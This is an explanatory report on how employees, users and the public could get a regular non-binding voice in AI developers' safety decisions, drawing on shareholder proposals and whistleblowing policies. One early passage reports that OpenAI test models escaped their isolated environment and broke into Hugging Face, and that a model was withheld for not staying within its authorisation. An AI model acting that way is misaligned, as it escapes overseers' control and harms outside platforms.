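# A regular non-binding voice for employees, users and the public in AI developers' safety decisions

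## Who decides about safety at an AI developer, and what a non-binding voice is

A non-binding voice in an AI developer's safety decisions lets people who own no shares in the company, mainly employees, users and members of the public, raise a safety concern and have the company consider it. The company remains free to refuse. Lawyers call a request precatory if the recipient may lawfully ignore it. Older models include shareholders' advisory votes at annual meetings. A non-binding voice matters in AI because a handful of companies decide, largely on their own, how much risk everyone else will run.

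A shareholder owns part of a company and can usually vote for its board of directors. The board selects and oversees the leadership team, which hires and manages the staff, according to Anthropic's 2023 description of its own governance. A stakeholder is anyone whom the company's decisions affect. The two groups overlap, since an engineer may also own stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, current and former employees and investors together held 47% of the company after its restructuring in October 2025. An employee speaks as a stakeholder when the right to speak comes from the job rather than from owning stock.

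A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, but Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is not. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests, even though the duty covers other stakeholders too.

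### The decisions at stake

OpenAI made nearly every kind of safety decision in public view during 2026. In July it disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It then had to decide whether to continue training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It also restricted what models could do inside its own research clusters, stopping work that could run code or reach the internet until staff had assessed it. In September OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra from release because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying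 within its authorisation (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

The choice of which risks to test for gets less attention. A developer normally sets this out in a safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it needs before it trains or releases a model. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it removed persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. Staffing decisions get even less attention. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denied. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both accounts, which agree that senior people in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risk.

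Whether an outside voice can influence these decisions depends partly on how quickly they must be made. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is too little time for a petition or public panel. But a choice about which risks to test for, or how many people should work on them, can stand for a year or more, which gives outsiders time to argue for a different one.

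### Who takes them now

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the first judgement. It is a committee of leaders from across the company whom top management appoints for one-year terms. The group reads the reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and also sets the budget and staffing for safety work. OpenAI's published rules also let leadership decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's main expert body on catastrophic risk therefore has a non-binding voice, though it sees the test results and advises the decision-maker directly.

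Two boards sit above OpenAI's chief executive. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the strongest safety power in the structure. It can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar chain, in which a model must pass a safety review at each stage from research to release, and a review may go up to the Safety Advisory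 Group, which the Foundation's committee oversees.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considered this encouraging but found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has any staff to help it. OpenAI has also not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee may stop. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still also sit on the corporation's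 board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a nonprofit parent. In 2023 the company described the trust as an independent body of five people who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can select and remove a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. The company relies on its safety framework for day-to-day decisions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision jointly with the chief executive on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and what to do about its release.

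The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the Trust has gained powers since. The new version relies on Risk Reports, which quantify the danger from all the models the company has deployed. Both the board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it depends partly on marginal risk (how much a model adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose), according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In April, the Trust also gained the right to request outside review of a Risk Report, to approve the company's choice of reviewers and to receive regular briefings, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). These rights give the Trust information and let it scrutinize the company's decisions, but they fall well short of a vote on every release.

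Google DeepMind is a division of a much larger listed company, and its arrangements look more conventional. Under the February 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the response when a model nears a dangerous capability. These bodies are under Google's executives, who are in turn under Alphabet's board, which the shareholders elect. No foundation or trust with a separate duty to the public oversees that board.

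None of these structures lets employees, users or the public choose who fills a seat. The closest the public has to a representative is the Delaware Attorney General, who under state law represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. For OpenAI's nonprofit, the beneficiaries are all of humanity. The Attorney General can bargain hard, as the 2025 restructuring showed, but ordinary people have no procedure for telling the Attorney General or the committee what they would like examined.

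### Being informed, being consulted and deciding

The usual scale for how much say people have in decisions comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst who had worked on federal urban programmes, set it out in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. The ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to win people over. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because people may listen and speak but cannot make anyone act. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, people share the decision or make it themselves.

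OpenAI's current arrangements for its stakeholders fall in the lower half of the scale. Employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which counts as informing. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the rules it published in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts and "other stakeholders", which is consultation at the company's discretion. The same document lists user feedback as one of several ways to detect a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring and press reports.

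A regular non-binding channel would rank as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, or as placation if it gave an advisory body permanent seats. It can't rank higher while the company makes the final decision. Arnstein's charge of tokenism therefore applies, and it is serious, since a company could collect advice for years without using it and still cite it in reply to critics. But the ladder ranks arrangements only by who holds power over the outcome. A suggestion box that nobody opens and a yearly staff vote that the board must answer in writing both count as consultation, though anyone with a safety concern would prefer the vote. Most design questions about a non-binding voice concern such differences within a rung.

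### Exit, voice and the value of coming back

People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave it or complain to it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that a credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but that where leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Loyalty delays departures, which gives complaints time to have an effect. Senior safety staff have left AI developers. Jan Leike, who ran a team at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems, quit in 2024, and TNW reported that the company's head of safety left in July 2026. Users can switch to a rival's product. Members of the public have only voice, because even someone who has never used a chatbot is exposed to a cyberattack that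 a model carries out.

A channel is a standing procedure for putting safety concerns to a developer, open all the time or at set intervals. Voice often takes the form of an open letter instead, but the signatories choose when to send it, the company doesn't have to answer, and whoever writes the next letter has to start again. A one-off consultation is not much better, because the company chooses when to hold it and never has to repeat it. When a channel's date is known in advance, supporters can organise and the company can prepare its evidence. Repetition also builds a record, so people can compare one year's result with the last and ask what happened to their previous request, which is harder for the company to dismiss than the request itself.

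The dealings between Not For Private Gain and OpenAI come close to this, even though the group has no formal standing with the company. The restructuring agreements required OpenAI to name, within a year, a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and to report publicly every year on progress toward the mission. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain noted, as it had in its previous update, that OpenAI had still not named the director, and it listed eight topics that the first annual report should cover. Christiano's appointment filled the seat that same month. OpenAI was bound to fill it anyway, so the episode is poor evidence that asking works, but it does show that asking is much easier when outsiders can check the company's actions against a written promise with a deadline.

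A regular schedule also has drawbacks. An annual round may fall months after the decision people cared about, and a company that knows the date can schedule an awkward release for the week after it. The rounds can also become a formality. Some of these problems can be reduced, for instance by letting a large enough group of supporters call an extra round.

Every channel has to settle who may speak. "Employees" might or might not include contractors, "users" might mean anyone with an account or only people who have proved they are real, and no company has a membership list for "the public". The channel also has to settle its agenda threshold, which is the number or share of supporters a concern needs before the company must consider it or put it to a vote. Where there is a vote, a turnout quorum may set the share of eligible people who must take part for the result to count. If the company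 has a duty to reply, it must answer with reasons by a deadline. Otherwise it can file the concern without answering. The hardest part to design is a reason for the company to comply. It may lawfully refuse, and no shareholder vote backs the request, so its leaders must have some other motive to agree, such as the fear of losing staff, the attention of a regulator or a promise they have already made in public.

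## Non-binding shareholder votes as the working model

Shareholders of American listed companies have had a regular non-binding voice since 1942. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, began requiring companies to include shareholders' proposals in the papers they send out before the annual meeting. The current version of the requirement, Rule 14a-8, sets out who may submit a proposal, how much support a proposal needs to be resubmitted, and what the company must print. The rule has produced decades of results, but it may not last much longer because the SEC proposed to abolish it in September 2026.

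The rule covers companies listed on a national stock exchange, plus some unlisted ones with enough assets and shareholders. Among AI developers, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed as of December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, so an outsider can't simply buy shares that would carry the right to file a proposal.

Under state law the board manages the company, and shareholders generally can't order it to make a particular business decision. They therefore phrase nearly all their proposals as requests, known as precatory proposals. Some estimates put these at about 98% of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). The main exception is a proposal to amend the bylaws, a company's internal rules of procedure, which shareholders in most states can change without the board's consent.

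### From filing to vote

To file a proposal, a shareholder must have held $2,000 worth of voting stock for three years, $15,000 worth for two years, or $25,000 worth for one. The SEC introduced these tiers in 2020. Before that, holding $2,000 worth for one year was enough. Under the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020), shareholders can file together but may not pool their holdings to qualify, so each must meet one of the tiers alone. Eligibility therefore depends on how much stock each filer has held and for how long, not on how many people file. A single qualifying shareholder can put a question to every voting shareholder of Microsoft, even though ten thousand people with $100 each could not.

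The filer gets one proposal per meeting and 500 words to make the case. The company must receive it at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's mailing. The filer must also offer to meet the company, in person or by video, between 10 and 30 days after filing. Some filers withdraw their proposals because the company agrees to do part of what they want. In 2021, a record year, filers withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals before the vote. Most of these deals are private, so nobody can measure what they achieved overall.

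A company can try to exclude the proposal from the vote. If the problem is procedural, such as missing proof of ownership, the company has 14 days to point it out and the filer has 14 days to fix it. The rule also lists 13 substantive grounds for exclusion. Companies most often claim that a proposal concerns "ordinary business", meaning the firm's everyday running. Since 1976 the SEC has made an exception for matters of significant public policy, giving the example that year of a request that a company not build a nuclear power plant. The exception doesn't cover requests that micromanage the company. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the chemical company DuPont exclude a proposal to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals one year sooner than it had planned. By that reasoning, a request for a report on how a developer oversees dangerous models would stand a much better chance than a request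 to delay one model by three months.

The company must give the SEC its reasons for leaving out a proposal at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, the document that sets out what shareholders will vote on. Until late 2025, companies usually asked SEC staff at the same time for a no-action letter, a statement that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The letters were not binding, and only a court could decide whether the company had to include the proposal, but companies and the shareholders making proposals nearly always accepted the staff's view.

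A proposal that isn't excluded or withdrawn goes into the proxy statement, usually with the board's reasons for opposing it. Most shareholders vote in advance through a proxy card, which authorises someone at the meeting to cast their votes as they instruct. The filer or a representative must attend the meeting to present the proposal. If neither does and they have no good reason, the company may refuse that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years. In 2026 shareholders submitted 627 proposals, 19% fewer than in 2025, and 398 came to a vote, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026).

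A losing proposal can return if it won enough support. A company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject if the latest vote was within the past three years and support in that vote was below 5% after one vote in the past five years, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. The old levels were 3%, 6% and 10%. Alphabet's shareholders voted in both 2025 and 2026 on a request for a report on the data used to train its AI, and about 12% supported it each time. That would have been enough under the old levels, but Alphabet could now exclude the proposal because the 15% level applies after a second vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings, concludes that the proposal can return in 2027, but it mistakenly applies the 15% level only after a third vote.

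### How AI proposals have fared

The first prominent votes went fairly well for the filers. In December 2023, about 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. A few months later, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a proposal about AI's risks to workers. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, had filed the proposal, and Apple had tried to exclude it. In May 2024, a similar misinformation proposal at Meta won only 16.7% of all votes but 53.6% of those cast by independent shareholders. The 53.6% figure comes from *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*, a press release by Open MIC, one of the groups that filed the proposal.

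Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Part of this is a general decline in support for environmental and social proposals. Hong, in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, found that support for most kinds of AI proposal had fallen less than support for other such proposals. The highest support at the three companies in 2026 was 18.4%, for a request that Amazon report on how data centres and AI would affect its climate targets.

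Few of these votes concern safety as AI developers use the word. Hong's list of topics includes child safety, surveillance, copyright, water use and weapons development, but not the risk that an advanced model escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. The votes are better evidence of how the procedure works than of what investors think about catastrophic risk.

Two proposals came close to asking for a channel for people without shares. In 2025 a shareholder asked Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, for a board committee to oversee AI, which would have been free to meet employees and customers. It won 3.56% of the vote. In May 2026 Joan Morris, who works in an Amazon warehouse in Georgia, asked the company for an advisory council on AI and automation made up mainly of hourly and frontline workers. It won 0.001%. Glass Lewis sees such results as a sign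 that investors won't override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. That may explain the Berkshire vote. But MarketBeat reported that Morris raised her proposal from the floor of the meeting, and most shareholders had probably already voted on cards that didn't include it. Her result is therefore weak evidence of how the large funds would have voted if Amazon had put the question to them.

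### Why the same vote can be 12% and 38%

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, meaning some shares carry more votes than others. At Alphabet, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold almost all the Class B shares, which make up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares but 58.9% of its votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about 53% of the votes between them, so no proposal can pass if they both oppose it.

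In the 2026 vote on training data, Alphabet's shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes, including abstentions, of which 1.51 billion (12.2%) were in favour. If holders of Class B shares cast all of their 8.36 billion votes against, everyone else cast about 4.01 billion, and about 38% of those were in favour. This is an estimate because Alphabet doesn't publish results by class. *Meta AGM Results*, by the newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov, makes a similar calculation for Meta by removing the votes of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg.

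| Meeting | Request | Support, all votes | Support without insiders' votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 16.7% | 53.6% | Open MIC |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% | Mr. CorpGov |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% | Mr. CorpGov |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% | *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* |
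| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% | *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% | *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* |

The insiders' votes also count towards the support a proposal needs to be filed again. The training data proposal could return every year with 38%, but at 12% the company can drop it after two attempts, even though more than a third of the other votes favoured it. Shareholders can't easily change the system. A 2026 proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1% of the vote, or an estimated 96% without Class B shares.

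Alphabet pays all employee stock compensation in Class C shares, which have no vote, and Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders file a proposal only if they own enough shares with a vote on it. A Google DeepMind researcher could therefore earn millions of dollars' worth of Alphabet stock and have no right to file a proposal about AI safety or vote on one.

### How often boards do what shareholders ask

For most of the rule's history, proposals that management opposed rarely won. In 1981 an SEC commissioner reported that they typically received less than 10% of the vote, and that staff could recall only two that had won a majority. Then pension funds and other institutions began to file proposals and vote for them. By 2003, 37% of corporate governance proposals that came to a vote won a majority.

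Boards could still refuse, and usually did. Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and Stephen Stubben (2010) studied proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004. After 2002, companies carried out more than 40% of them, nearly double the earlier rate but still less than half. Most proposals concerned how the company was governed, such as its takeover defences, which a board can often change without giving up any revenue. Delaying a profitable model would cost a developer much more, so developers would probably carry out safety requests less often.

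The changes look larger over a longer period. In 2002, 61% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had a staggered board, where only some of the directors face election each year. After years of proposals against staggered boards, the share had fallen to 12% by 2022. Proxy access, which lets large long-term shareholders put their own candidates on the company's ballot, spread from under 1% of the index in 2014 to 85% in 2024. The proposals don't explain all of the change in the early 2000s, because accounting scandals at Enron and other firms also made boards more anxious to look responsive. But smaller companies, which receive fewer proposals, have adopted these reforms much less often, as one would expect if the proposals mattered.

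Shareholders called for advisory votes on executive pay, known as say on pay, in a wave of proposals in the 2000s, and in 2010 Congress required companies to hold one at least every three years. *Say Pays!* (Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, 2016) compared American companies where a proposal to introduce a pay vote narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed. Such companies should be much alike apart from the result, so later differences probably come from the vote. Adopting say on pay raised a company's market value by about 5% and improved its later profits, but it had little effect on how much executives earned or in what form. The paper concluded that the vote works as a regular test of confidence in the chief executive. A regular vote on safety might similarly make executives more careful in general without producing the particular measure that people voted for.

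Some proposals seem to have an effect despite losing heavily. In 1970 activists put two proposals to a vote at General Motors. One asked for a committee, similar to a stakeholder panel, with representatives of various interests to report on the company's record on air pollution and vehicle safety. Both proposals won less than 3% of the vote. Within months General Motors had appointed its first African-American director and set up board committees to supervise its environmental and social work. Something similar may have happened at Alphabet, which created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and then cited it as a reason to reject the 2026 proposal on AI oversight. It is not clear what either company would have done without the proposals.

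### Why boards care about a vote they can ignore

Directors need shareholders' votes to keep their seats. In the late 1990s, pension funds began campaigning against directors who ignored majority votes. The threat became routine because of proxy advisers, firms that tell large investors how to vote. The two leading advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. In 2000, ISS adopted a policy of generally recommending votes against directors who failed to carry out a majority-backed proposal in time. Glass Lewis expects boards to respond in some way once a proposal wins more than 30% of the vote. A fund manager with hundreds of proposals to vote on often follows such recommendations or a similar in-house rule, so a board that ignores one vote can expect more votes against its directors at the next election. Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben found that directors who carried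 out majority-backed proposals were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats.

The threat became stronger as companies changed how they elect directors. Under the older plurality rule, a director with no opponent could win with a single vote. By 2017 nearly 90% of the S&P 500 required directors to win a majority, a change shareholders had also won through proposals. Investors now also use these elections to defend their right to file proposals. In 2026 they campaigned against Patricia Stonesifer, an Amazon director since 1997, because she sat on the committee they held responsible for leaving proposals off the ballot, according to PRI's *AMAZON.COM, INC. | Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*.

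Dual-class shares weaken this threat too. John Elkann, a Meta director, won re-election in 2026 with 82.7% of the vote, but would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes.

Shareholders can also sell their shares, which Hirschman called exit. If enough of them do, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of executives' stock. But the investors who care most about safety would be selling to people who care less. Index funds, which hold every company in a market index, can't sell a company they dislike while it stays in the index, so they must rely on their votes.

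A shareholder proposal puts public pressure on a board whatever level of support it wins, because every voting shareholder sees the criticism and the board has to defend itself publicly if it wants to defeat the proposal. It also gives investors something to organise around. In 2025, a proposal that Microsoft review whether customers use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights won over 26% of the vote. The proposal returns to the ballot on December 8, 2026, and its filers now hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

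Employees, users and the public could borrow publicity without owning any shares, but they have no vote on directors and nothing to sell.

### The SEC withdraws

The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, questioned the legal basis for non-binding shareholder proposals in a speech in October 2025. About 65% of S&P 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law allows "proper business" at an annual meeting without defining it. Atkins cited an article by a Delaware lawyer who argued that shareholders have no inherent right to make non-binding proposals, because Delaware law puts the board in charge and leaves companies to write most of their own rules. Atkins suggested that a company could exclude such proposals if it had a lawyer's opinion supporting this view. Other lawyers disagree. They argue that people with the right to elect and remove directors must also have the right to advise them, because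 Delaware law grants shareholders powers "incidental" to the ones it lists. Delaware's Supreme Court hasn't decided the question, though the SEC could ask it to.

In November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop judging most exclusions of shareholder proposals for the coming proxy season. A company that said it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal would receive a letter of no objection. The Council of Institutional Investors protested that the staff had been a fair arbiter in *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

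By mid-June 2026, companies had included 66% of known shareholder proposals, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Reuters figures in IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026). But filers had also changed what they asked for. Social and environmental proposals each fell by about a third, while governance proposals, which are harder to exclude, rose by about 21%. Amazon, however, kept all seven proposals it tried to exclude in 2026 off the ballot, whereas four of the twelve it tried to exclude in 2025 had reached a vote. Across the market, shareholders brought six lawsuits over exclusions, after decades with hardly any. Three were settled, two went largely in the companies' favor and one went in the shareholder's. In August 2026, SEC staff stopped responding to exclusion requests altogether.

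On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. It now argues, in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and has held back state law. If the rule is rescinded, state law and each company's own documents would decide whether shareholders can put proposals on the ballot. Comments closed on November 20. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), considers approval likely because Republicans appointed all the current commissioners, but says opponents may sue. The change is unlikely to affect annual meetings in 2027, but a developer that lists its shares after that may never be subject to the rule.

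Companies can keep the shareholder proposal procedure voluntarily. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). A company could extend a similar promise to people without shares. Delaware's statute lets a company's bylaws deal with the rights and powers of its employees as well as its stockholders, though it doesn't list users or the public. The state's Supreme Court has distinguished bylaws that dictate a business decision, which shareholders can't adopt, from bylaws that set the process for making one, which they sometimes can. A bylaw requiring the board to consider an annual staff vote on safety would arguably concern process.

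## Reporting lines for individual employees

An employee who thinks an AI developer is about to release a dangerous model can object without owning shares. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have reporting lines, which are standing procedures that let one person raise a concern with the company, often anonymously and without going through a manager. Someone who reports wrongdoing or danger is a whistleblower, whether they use such a line or go to a regulator or the press.

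These lines became a public issue in 2024 because OpenAI had been making departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and losing their vested equity, the stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put about $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the letter's two main complaints: that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected only people who reported lawbreaking, when many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal.

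The letter asked developers for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, in the same year. In July 2025, AIWI launched *AI Companies*, an open call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies so that staff can judge whether the reporting lines are safe to use.

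### One concern inside OpenAI

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI believes that a model due out next month could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that the safeguards against this are too weak. In its Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026, OpenAI distinguishes AI safety concerns from misconduct. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The policy lists weak safeguards against known misuse as one example. Misconduct covers breaches of the law or of company policy, and dangers to health and safety at work.

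The engineer's case therefore counts as a safety concern. If a manager had deliberately skipped a test that the Preparedness Framework requires, the case could fall under either heading, because the policy lists failures to follow the framework as safety concerns and intentional breaches of AI safety rules as misconduct. The label matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct but only reviews safety concerns.

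OpenAI's policy covers everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. OpenAI wants them to raise safety concerns first in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because judging these concerns takes a lot of background knowledge. But they can go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The line accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can ask follow-up questions through it without learning who the reporter is. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them. The details in a report can still reveal who wrote it, for instance if only five people have seen the test result it describes.

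Compliance then reviews the report with subject experts. They must determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which is a narrower question than whether the safeguards are good enough. If so, they can treat the matter as a business or policy decision already being made by the right people. If not, they can refer it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. OpenAI stresses that the review is not a formal investigation, and the policy does not delay the launch during the review.

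After the engineer reports a dangerous model, Compliance tells them when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for this and doesn't require it to give reasons. People who report misconduct, such as bullying by a manager, get a timetable. OpenAI aims to acknowledge their report within two business days and commits to updating them within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, such as harassment or retaliation, it may check in with them again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

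OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, which for a safety concern means reasonably believing that the issue needs more attention. The ban covers dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so someone who reports a concern and later gets a bad review may struggle to prove that it was a punishment. Staff may also report to outside authorities, including Congress, the SEC and a hotline run by California's Attorney General, without telling OpenAI first. This permission doesn't cover journalists or independent safety groups, except in narrow circumstances under EU law. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* covers OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over alleged leaks to an independent safety group.

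OpenAI's earlier version of the policy, published in October 2024, was three pages long and would have given the engineer much less. It covered AI safety only where someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. A worry about a lawful launch counted as a concern about a business decision, and OpenAI referred those to the team responsible for the subject, which could be the team that had made the decision. The policy set no deadlines, and reporters who gave their names got feedback case by case. The old version was stronger in one respect, because it forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. The main text of the new version has no such ban.

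AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy. OpenAI replied that it was already rewriting the policy, so it is unclear how much the recommendations influenced the new version. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version at least partly meets eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI gave Compliance the central role, which reduces its reliance on its own lawyers. It also created a separate category for safety concerns and introduced deadlines. AIWI probably gives OpenAI too much credit for the deadlines, because they apply only to misconduct reports.

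An employee who disagrees with the outcome also has no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy doesn't state how independent Compliance is of executives and the legal department, or whether staff could enforce the promise against retaliation in court. OpenAI doesn't publish how many reports it receives or what comes of them. AIWI still rated the policy the most comprehensive of any leading developer's, though most of the others hadn't published theirs.

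### What the other developers publish

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX, and their reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. Since the officer helps to run the scaling policy, employees may well be reporting to someone whose decision they are questioning.

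A reporting line for policy breaches also doesn't cover the complaint that the policy is too weak. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, an employee who thought the new version was a mistake would have had no breach to report. In a late 2025 survey, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its whistleblowing rules also cover credible safety concerns that involve no policy violation, but those wider rules were not public. However, Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its line works and to have it reviewed internally and externally, and AIWI knew of no other leading developer that had publicly promised this.

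Google DeepMind answered the same survey by pointing to Google's public code of conduct and to several internal policies. AIWI doesn't count that as publishing a whistleblowing policy, because outsiders can't see how the company handles a report. AIWI also cites a comparison of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked in the bottom three.

xAI had not published its policy by January 2026, and its survey answers suggest that the line is narrow. It covers violations of laws and regulations, but not breaches of the company's own safety framework or concerns about a lawful model. xAI allows anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the sender. All four companies that answered the section on whistleblowing, including xAI, said that the people who run the line can investigate senior management without asking permission. Nobody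 outside the companies has checked these answers.

Meta hadn't published a policy by January 2026 either. Its staff have probably learned more from its treatment of one former employee than they would from a policy. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of public policy, wrote a critical memoir called *Careless People*, and Meta enforced a clause in her contract that bars her from promoting it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes her on stage in London in late 2025, sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. Another AI company, which AIWI declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

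### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required some developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting line since January 2026. The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions in late January 2026. Others come under the law as they train larger models.

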